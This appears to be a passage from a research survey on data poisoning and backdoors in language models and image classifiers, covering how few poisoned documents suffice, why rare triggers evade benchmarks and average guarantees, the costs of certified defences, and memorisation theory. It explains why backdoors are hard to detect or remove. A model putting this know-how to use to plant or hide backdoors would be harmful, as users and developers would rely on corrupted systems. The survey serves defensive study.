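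Training against the unwanted behaviour worked much faster. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned the poisoned models on German questions with English answers. About 100 such examples cut the backdoor's success rate to below 30 per cent in GPT-3.5 Turbo, and 2,000 cut it to almost zero in Pythia. However, they knew that the backdoor produced German, and a developer who does not know what a backdoor does cannot write examples against it as easily.

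Souly and colleagues did not test whether their pretraining backdoors survive the full training of a commercial assistant, and they cite conflicting evidence from others. They also note that they studied only simple behaviours. More complex ones may need more poisoned documents. The largest model had 13 billion parameters, so the number needed may not stay constant for much larger models.

*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) studies the complexity of backdoors for agents and whether they survive three further stages of training after pretraining, in models with up to 4 billion parameters. Each of its runs with less than 0.1 per cent poison used a single seed. It reports both the success rate of one attempt and the chance of at least one success in 32. These can differ widely. If attempts are independent, a backdoor that works 5 per cent of the time has an 81 per cent chance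 of working at least once in 32 attempts.

### How clean performance depends on the fraction

Studying backdoors does not show how poison affects a model's performance on ordinary text. In *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, Halder, Dey and Pehlevan first work out this effect for smooth problems. Let R be the clean risk, R_Q the average loss on the poison, and θ₀ the parameters that minimise R.

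1. Training on contaminated data minimises (1 − ε)R + εR_Q.
2. As with influence functions, the parameters move by about −εH⁻¹g, where g is the gradient of R_Q at θ₀ and H is the matrix of second derivatives of R there.
3. The gradient of R is zero at θ₀, so a small move v raises R by about ½vᵀHv, with no term proportional to v.
4. Inserting the move from step 2 gives an increase in clean risk of about (ε²/2)·gᵀH⁻¹g.

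For example, suppose a learner estimates a mean with loss (x − θ)²/2. The clean data have mean 0, and every poisoned point equals 10. The estimate moves by 10ε, and the clean risk rises by 50ε². Reducing ε from 1 per cent to 0.1 per cent cuts the move from 0.1 to 0.01 and the rise in clean risk from 0.005 to 0.00005. Clean risk is therefore much less sensitive to small contamination than the parameters are.

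The proof assumes that the losses equal their Taylor series near θ₀, that the risk curves upwards in every direction there, and that training reaches the minimum. Under these conditions, the increase in clean risk can contain only whole-number powers of ε.

The measurements did not follow this rule. Halder and colleagues trained models with 135 million to 1.3 billion parameters on web text poisoned with short conversations in which a trigger produced either random characters or French. They used larger shares of poison than backdoor experiments usually do, and compared each model's perplexity on clean text with that of a model trained the same way without poison. The relative increase was close to Cεᵃ, where a was generally not a whole number. The exponent started near 1, then fell towards 0 in the smaller models and rose above 1 in the larger ones as training went on.

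The largest model trained on 39.9 billion tokens, twice what the stated formula gives for its size. Since the exponent changes during training, part of the apparent effect of model size may come from this longer training.

### Where a fractional exponent could come from

Halder and colleagues' explanation starts with heavy-tailed data, in which rare, extreme examples carry useful information. Suppose a learner clips every value at a level τ, and the chance that a clean value exceeds t falls like t^(−q). Clipping loses part of the clean tail, which introduces an error of order τ^(−(q−1)). Poison can add an error of order ετ. The two errors are equal when τ is of order ε^(−1/q), which makes each of order ε^(1−1/q), the same rate as for a trimmed mean of data with q bounded moments. The clean risk depends on the square of the error, so it rises like ε^(2−2/q). For q = 3, the exponent is 4/3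 instead of 2.

This assumes plenty of data for every parameter. If each parameter depends on only a few examples, a single poisoned one can largely determine its value. A share of order ε of the parameters then has an error of order τ, whereas with plenty of data all of them have an error of order ετ. With the best choice of τ, the clean risk in Halder and colleagues' model grows as ε^(q/(q+2)), or ε^0.6 for q = 3. Cutting the contamination by a factor of 100 reduces the damage about 460-fold with plenty of data but only 16-fold with scarce data. Their simulations of the model matched both predictions.

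Language model training does not clip the data in this way, but Halder and colleagues suggest that limited training time has a similar effect. In a direction where the risk has curvature λ, training for a time T covers a share 1 − e^(−λT) of the distance to the optimum, which is nearly all of it in steep directions and very little in flat ones. Longer training learns more from the clean data but also lets poison push the model further along the flat directions. A fractional exponent can result if the share of directions with curvature below x falls like x^α as x approaches zero, and the clean and poisoned data both affect these directions according to power laws.

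They measured α at about 0.33 in a model with 168 million parameters. With neutral values for the quantities they did not measure, their formula gives a = 2 − 2/(2 + α), or about 1.14. At that exponent, cutting the contamination by a factor of 100 reduces the damage by a factor of about 190, compared with 10,000 under the ε² rule.

The explanation is incomplete. It obtains a fractional power by letting the training time grow as ε shrinks, while the experiments compare different values of ε after the same amount of training. At a fixed time, the formula is a sum of terms in ε and ε². If the terms are positive, the sum can look like a power between 1 and 2 over a narrow range of ε, but it cannot produce the exponents below 1 observed in the smaller models. Halder and colleagues present the link to language models as a hypothesis that needs further work.

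For backdoors, the value of the exponent a hardly matters. If poisoning 1 per cent of the data raised perplexity on clean text by 5 per cent, then with a = 1.14 the 0.00016 per cent that Souly and colleagues used for their largest model would raise it by about 0.0002 per cent. Even with a = 0.5, the increase would be only 0.06 per cent. Average clean loss can therefore depend on the share of poison and stay almost unchanged even when there are enough poisoned documents for the backdoor to work.

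### Triggers too rare for an average

Let p be the probability that an input from the clean distribution contains the trigger, and let e be the model's error rate on such inputs. They contribute pe to the overall error rate. If a guarantee limits the overall error rate to r, then

e ≤ r/p,

which says something only if r is below p.

Suppose a guarantee gives r = 0.1%. If a fraction p = 1% of clean inputs contain the trigger, the model can be wrong on at most r/p = 10% of them. If only one clean input in a billion contains it, r/p is a million, so the guarantee allows the model to be wrong on every input with the trigger. To limit the error on those inputs to 10%, r would have to be one in ten billion.

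Kearns and Li showed that under malicious noise, no learner can guarantee an overall error rate much below ε, so a better algorithm cannot close this gap completely. Even the best possible average guarantee does not protect against triggers rarer than about ε. For the largest model of Souly and colleagues, that means any trigger that occurs in fewer than about one in 600,000 clean inputs. If clean text never contains the trigger, every training document containing it is poisoned, however large the dataset is.

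Ordinary tests miss the backdoor for the same reason. If one input in a billion contains the trigger, a benchmark of 10,000 questions has about a one in 100,000 chance of including it. Souly and colleagues compared one of their poisoned Pythia models with the original on eight standard benchmarks, and no score differed by more than one percentage point. But after release, p no longer matters much, because the attacker can type the trigger as often as they like.

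A backdoor is easier to notice when its trigger is more common. If one prompt in a thousand came from a user called Michael, the backdoor in *Homeopathic Learning* would produce about six unexpected German answers in every 10,000 prompts. According to *SilentCall*, attackers also need enough clean examples to teach the model to limit the behaviour to the trigger. If poisoned examples outnumber clean ones, the backdoor tends to appear without the trigger and becomes easy to detect.

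### What a guarantee would cost

The survey *Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026) groups defences by whether they remove suspicious examples before training, limit their effect during training, or look for a backdoor afterwards. The filters described earlier cannot easily remove 250 poisoned documents from a dataset of 260 billion tokens. For example, Tran and colleagues' guarantee would hold at ε = 0.00016% only if the average internal features of the poisoned documents were about 1,900 standard deviations from those of the clean ones.

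Differential privacy limits the effect of a fixed number of documents, so in principle it suits this attack better. But 250 documents can still multiply the probability of any behaviour by up to e^(250α). At α = 1 this factor is about 10¹⁰⁸, which is too large to be a useful guarantee. To keep it to at most e, or about 2.7, a developer would need an α of at most 0.004 for each document, which would reduce the model's accuracy.

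With the partition-and-vote certificate, each added document can reduce the winner's lead by two votes. The winner therefore needs a lead of more than 500 votes to withstand 250 added documents, which requires at least 501 models even if they all agree. If only 80 per cent vote for the winner and the rest all choose the same alternative, the developer needs about 835 models.

Dividing 260 billion tokens among 501 models leaves each with about 520 million, enough for a Chinchilla-optimal model with 26 million parameters. All 501 together would have 13 billion parameters, as many as the single model they replace, and training them would take only about 1/500 as much computation. But a model with 26 million parameters is far too small to make a useful assistant. The developer could instead train 501 models with 13 billion parameters each on the same small parts of the data, but would then have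 to run 6.5 trillion parameters for every token generated.

Voting also works poorly for open-ended text. Models can vote on whether to refuse a request, but many different words may be acceptable as the next word of an essay, and the votes will split among them. To certify a whole answer, the developer needs the winning token to have a large enough lead at every position.

Voting takes less compute if the developer trusts the pretrained model and suspects only the fine-tuning data. Protecting against 90 poisoned examples requires at least 181 voting models. With 100,000 fine-tuning examples, each could train on about 550, and all of them could share the pretrained model and differ only in small adapters. Every answer would still require 181 runs.

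If attackers can plant only a fixed number of documents, larger datasets make certificates more practical. Certifying against 250 poisoned documents would mean splitting the dataset among 501 models. With 15 trillion tokens, each model would receive about 30 billion, enough to train 1.5 billion parameters. But attackers could plant more than the 250 documents that were enough for one attack. Certifying against 2,500 would mean splitting the same dataset among 5,001 models with about 150 million parameters each.

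The certificate assumes that one poisoned document controls a model's vote. This is very pessimistic, since even 100 poisoned documents failed in the experiments of Souly and colleagues. If each of 501 unanimous models needed 250 poisoned documents of its own, an attacker would have to plant about 63,000 to win the vote, instead of 251. Nobody has proved this larger figure, which assumes that the experimental results hold for much smaller models than those Souly and colleagues pretrained.

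## The conflict between stability and learning from few examples

Certificates and privacy guarantees prevent any small group of training examples from deciding a prediction, but sometimes a small group is the only evidence available. A language model might learn a minor poet's birthplace from only three web pages, and an attacker can write that many.

This suggests that stability conflicts with usefulness:

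1. Real data contain many rare facts, each found in only a few examples, and a useful learner gets many of them right.
2. To get such a fact right, the learner has to let those few examples decide its answer.
3. If an answer is stable against changes to any k examples, then no k examples can decide it.
4. An attacker can write false examples that look just like genuine rare ones.
5. The learner must therefore either believe both kinds, which makes it unstable, or ignore both, which makes it wrong about rare facts.

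Step 3 follows from the definition of stability. A certificate of 64 means that the model would have given the same answer if any 64 training examples had been deleted, so that answer cannot have depended on 64 examples or fewer. The conflict is more serious when more of the model's accuracy comes from rare facts, and when nothing distinguishes those facts from poison.

### Why an accurate learner memorises

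*Does Learning Require Memorization?* (Feldman, 2019) treats the clean distribution as a mixture of many subpopulations, such as bird species photographed from different angles. A learner memorises an example's label to the extent that training on the example raises the probability of predicting that label correctly.

In one of his cases, applied to 1,000 training examples and two equally likely labels, half the data come from 500 uncommon subpopulations, each with a frequency of one in a thousand. The other half come from 500,000 extremely rare ones, each with a frequency of one in a million. Knowing the label of one subpopulation doesn't help predict the label of another.

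On average, about 184 of the uncommon subpopulations and 500 of the extremely rare ones appear exactly once in the training data. Memorising the 184 labels lowers the error rate by 9.2 percentage points, because the learner would otherwise have to guess. Memorising the 500 lowers it by only 0.025 points. But the learner cannot tell which of the 684 examples are worth memorising, because each occurs only once. The best it can do is memorise them all, which gives an error rate of about 34 per cent, compared with about 43 per cent if it guesses on all of them.

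Feldman proves in general that each such example a learner gets wrong raises the error rate, on average, by the expected frequency of the example's subpopulation. The total increase is large when many subpopulations have a frequency of around 1/n, where n is the number of training examples, as in the long-tailed distributions typical of images and text.

Memorising can be the best policy even when some labels are false. If a random tenth of the labels that occur once were wrong, memorising them all would still lower the error rate in the example by about 7.4 percentage points. A developer who cares about average error should therefore memorise labels that occur once, even though this lets an attacker choose the answer for any subpopulation missing from the clean data.

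A stable learner cannot follow this policy. If changing one example can change the probability of any prediction by at most γ, the learner cannot memorise any label by more than γ. In the example, a learner that satisfies differential privacy with α = 0.1 can be right at most 55 per cent of the time about a label it has seen once, so it gains only about one of the 9.2 points.

### Memorised examples in real networks

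Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, tested the theory on image classifiers. They trained 2,000 networks, each on a random 70 per cent of the training images in ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. For each image, they compared the networks trained with it to those trained without it.

For about 32 per cent of the images, training on the image raised the chance of classifying it correctly by at least 30 percentage points. Some of these images were unusual but correctly labelled, while others were ambiguous or mislabelled. Removing all of these memorised images from the training data lowered test accuracy by about 3.4 percentage points, compared with 2.6 points for removing the same number of random images. The memorised images therefore contributed more to test accuracy than average, although most of the accuracy remained without them.

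Feldman and Zhang also found 1,462 images in the ImageNet test set, or 2.9 per cent, for which a single memorised training image of the same class raised the chance of a correct answer by at least 15 percentage points. For 1,298 of them, only one training image had an effect that large. An attacker who deleted that training image would make a correct answer on the test image much less likely but would barely change average accuracy.

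CIFAR-100 is a set of small images in 100 classes. Removing all the training images on which the correct classification of particular test images depended reduced accuracy on those 888 test images from 72 to 45 per cent, but overall accuracy fell only from 76.1 to 73.5 per cent. Some of the dependence comes from the way the datasets were put together, since the most strongly linked pairs of training and test images were nearly always near-duplicates or photographs from the same series. But more than 80 per cent of the pairs had weaker links, and most of these showed similar objects in unrelated photographs.

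*An Empirical Study of Memorization in NLP* (2022) extended the tests to language tasks, and later reviewers count its results as support for the theory. However, the survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025) says it is unclear how far the proofs apply to typical datasets.

Recent work suggests that more data can ease the conflict. *Trade-offs in Data Memorization via Strong Data Processing Inequalities* (Feldman, Kornowski and Lyu, 2025) studies several simple classification problems with d measurements per example. With only a constant number of examples, an accurate learner must retain on the order of d bits about them. This amount falls as the number of examples grows, at a rate that depends on the problem. *Tighter Information-Theoretic Generalization Bounds* (2026) also distinguishes this gradual decrease from earlier lower bounds. But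 more data help with a particular fact only if they include more examples of it, and a larger crawl of the web also brings in new facts that appear only once.

Memorising an example may also improve accuracy outside its own subpopulation. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) argues that a model can combine rare features it has memorised to handle new inputs. If so, counting only test examples from the same subpopulation underestimates the accuracy a learner loses by not memorising.

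### Who pays for stability

Feldman's theory predicts that limiting memorisation raises error more on small groups than on large ones. In one calculation, two groups each consist of 5,000 subpopulations with ten possible labels. The larger group supplies 50,000 training examples and the smaller one 10,000. If memorisation of any label is capped at 0.5, the learner's error rises by 1.5 percentage points on the larger group and 3.5 points on the smaller one.

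Experiments with private training often show this pattern. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2019), in *Differential Privacy Has Disparate Impact on Model Accuracy*, found that a gender classifier trained with DP-SGD was much less accurate on black faces than on white ones, and the gap was wider than without privacy. They attribute this to clipping and noise, which disproportionately affect underrepresented and more complex groups. In one experiment from *Removing Disparate Impact of Differentially Private Stochastic Gradient Descent on Model Accuracy* (2020), private training lowered accuracy by 7 percentage points on the well-represented classes and by 68 points on the underrepresented one.

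But the same paper found that on Adult and Dutch, two datasets about people, the minority did not always lose more accuracy. It suggests that the outcome also depends on the model, the privacy method and how complex each group's data are. The survey *SoK* (2023) cites work that found a disparity even when the data were only slightly unbalanced and the privacy guarantees were loose. It also cites a comparison in which PATE, which adds noise to a vote among models trained on separate parts of the data, had a smaller disparity than DP-SGD at similar privacy levels.

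These measurements concern privacy, but a simple count shows that a partition-and-vote certificate can reduce accuracy on small groups. Suppose 501 models vote and a group has 200 examples in the training data. At most 200 models were trained on any of those examples, so at least 301 were not. If the right answer for this group differs from the answer for everyone else and can't be inferred from the other data, the majority will usually get it wrong.

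### The lethal dose conjecture

*Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (Wang, Levine and Feizi, 2022) proposes a general limit on stability. For a given test input, let n be the smallest number of clean examples from which some learner can predict the most likely label with at least a fixed probability. The conjecture is that, for any "plausible" learner trained on N examples, an attacker can reduce the chance of a correct answer to that of a random guess by inserting or removing on the order of N/n examples. The "plausible" condition excludes learners that ignore their data and always return the same label.

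Suppose one example in 100,000 mentions a certain fact and nothing else hints at it. A learner then needs about 100,000 examples to see it, so n is about 100,000. In a dataset of ten million examples, the lethal dose is on the order of 100, which is also the number of genuine examples that mention the fact. For isolated facts like this, the attacker needs roughly as many examples as there are genuine ones.

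The conjecture also implies that a learner can be more stable if it needs less data. A partition-and-vote learner with N/n parts withstands on the order of N/n changes, so it can be more stable when n is smaller. Wang and colleagues demonstrated this with data augmentation, which trains each model on altered copies of its images. On CIFAR-10, the models needed half as much data for the same accuracy, and the certificates roughly doubled. On a set of traffic signs, the models needed between a quarter and a third as much, and the certificates more than tripled. Stability therefore conflicts with learning isolated facts, but not with learning from little data in general.

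Wang and colleagues prove matching bounds in three settings:

- **Unrelated labels.** There are m equally common inputs, and the label of one reveals nothing about the others. A learner needs on the order of m clean examples, and poisoning a fraction of order 1/m defeats it.
- **One input per label.** There are k inputs and k labels, and the learner has to find out which belongs to which. The same result holds with k in place of m.
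- **Bell curves.** Each of k classes follows a bell curve around an unknown centre. A learner needs at least on the order of k/Δ examples, and poisoning a fraction of order Δ/k defeats it. Here Δ is small if the input is almost equally far from the two nearest centres.

Their more general argument compares two distributions at a total variation distance of δ. Telling them apart takes at least on the order of 1/δ clean examples. By the coupling argument, an attacker can make N examples from one distribution look like examples from the other by changing δN of them on average. This supports the conjecture only if about 1/δ examples are also enough to tell the distributions apart.

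The conjectured rule cannot hold for every task with noisy labels. If a coin lands heads 51 per cent of the time, it takes about 10,000 tosses to identify the likelier side with 98 per cent reliability, so N/n is 100 for a million tosses. But heads will lead by about 20,000, and each insertion or removal changes the lead by only one, so a simple majority withstands far more than 100 changes. The bell-curve result has a similar gap, because it shows that n is at least of order k/Δ but gives no upper bound of the same order. The rule fits best when evidence is rare but clear, as with isolated facts.

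The conjecture also concerns each test input separately. *What Distributions are Robust to Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks for Linear Learners?* (2023) points out that it may therefore overstate how much an attacker can reduce average accuracy, since one set of poisoned examples may not be able to affect many inputs at once.

### Does the conjecture fit language models?

Under the conjecture, the number of poisoned examples that the best learner can withstand may grow in proportion to the dataset. Souly and colleagues found that 250 poisoned documents were enough to create a backdoor at every dataset size they tested. This is consistent with the conjecture, which only limits how well the best learner can do. Ordinary training may do worse.

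What the experiments imply about ordinary training depends on n, the amount of clean data a model needs to learn to ignore the trigger. Ordinary text contains many unfamiliar phrases followed by normal prose, so a model can probably learn from it not to write gibberish after a strange phrase. If the smallest dataset in the experiments, 6 billion tokens, is enough to learn this, then N/n is at least 43 for the largest, 260 billion tokens. The best learner should then withstand many times more poison on the largest dataset than on the smallest, but ordinary training does not. Comparing 43 directly with 250 would mean little, because the conjecture leaves out constant factors.

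If clean data contain no information about how to respond to the trigger, no finite amount of them is enough, and even one poisoned document could determine the answer. This describes a false claim about an obscure person better than it describes a command to write gibberish. The 250-document result is therefore probably evidence that ordinary training resists simple backdoors far less well than the best learner would, but better training would not remove the vulnerability for isolated facts.

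### Backdoors as natural features

Step 4 of the argument is that an attacker can make poison look like genuine rare data. Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) make the stronger claim in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* that, without assumptions about the data or the attack, nothing distinguishes a backdoor from a natural feature.

They pasted hats onto some of the cat photographs in ImageNet and left the labels unchanged. A model trained on these images tended to classify other animals and objects as cats if they had a hat. The labels on the poisoned images were still correct, and cats in hats could easily occur in clean data. They also found a trigger that required no poisoning. Adding a tennis ball to an image made an ordinary ImageNet model more likely to predict "tennis ball", whatever else the image showed.

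*Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) had already reported that most types of planted backdoor have natural counterparts in models trained on clean data. *EX-RAY* (2021), however, presents a method for distinguishing planted backdoors from natural ones. It compares the internal features that a suspected trigger activates with those that normally separate the two classes, and treats the backdoor as natural if they are similar. This does not refute Khaddaj and colleagues, because the method relies on the assumption that planted triggers work through different features from natural ones.

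Khaddaj and colleagues argue that every defence needs an assumption of this kind. Filters on internal features assume that those features distinguish poisoned examples from clean ones. Partition-and-vote methods assume that a model can do well using only features that occur in more examples than the attacker can poison. Feldman's account of long-tailed data makes this second assumption doubtful.

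They themselves assume that the trigger is the strongest feature in the data. They measure a feature's strength by how much adding one training example with the feature changes the model's output on other inputs that have it. A working backdoor's trigger must be strong at some number of poisoned examples, because it has no effect on the output without poison and determines the output with enough poison. If a natural feature were stronger, it would make an even better trigger.

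To find the strongest feature, they trained 100,000 networks on random halves of CIFAR-10 and estimated how much each training image affected the output on every other image. They then searched for groups of images that strongly supported one another and removed the 10 per cent of images that appeared most often in these groups.

The assumption held in seven of their eight test settings. In the other, 5 per cent of the images were poisoned, and even half of the poison was enough to saturate the backdoor, so one more poisoned image made no difference. Training on random subsets containing 30 per cent of the data solved this problem. The researchers then removed 20 per cent of the images and retrained, after which accuracy on images with the trigger was between 83 and 85 per cent in all eight settings. In one setting it rose from 20 to 85 per cent, compared with 31 per cent for spectral signatures.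 An earlier method by Jin and colleagues did slightly better in six settings but reached only 71 per cent in one of the others.

The defence lowered accuracy on clean images by 1.6 to 3.3 percentage points. When 1.5 per cent of the images were poisoned, at least 85 per cent of the images it removed were clean. By this definition, rare facts can also be strong features. Khaddaj and colleagues give the example of a rare dog breed, for which one more photograph quickly improves accuracy. A defence that searches for strong features may therefore remove the examples that Feldman's learner most needs to memorise.

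### Where the data came from

Provenance, the record of where data came from, can separate examples whose contents look alike, such as the same sentence on a national archive's web page and on a site registered last week. Trusted samples also provide outside information, but a sample of practical size will usually miss an isolated fact.

A developer can build provenance into a certificate by partitioning the training data by website instead of by document. With 501 models, 250 poisoned documents on one website then affect one vote instead of up to 250. To change 250 votes, an attacker must plant text on at least 250 websites. This helps to the extent that independent sources are harder to fake than documents.

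However, attackers can register many websites or post on reputable ones. In a public discussion section, the name of the site is of little use for identifying who wrote the text. Developers would also need to know the author or account, which web crawls often do not record reliably.

Provenance also does not help with genuine facts that have only one source. If a village's history appears only on a local enthusiast's website, a learner that requires several independent sources will not learn it. A learner that trusts established sources more will favour the people and places those sources already cover. The developer can check the website and decide to trust it, but the learner's answers about the village are then only as secure as that website.
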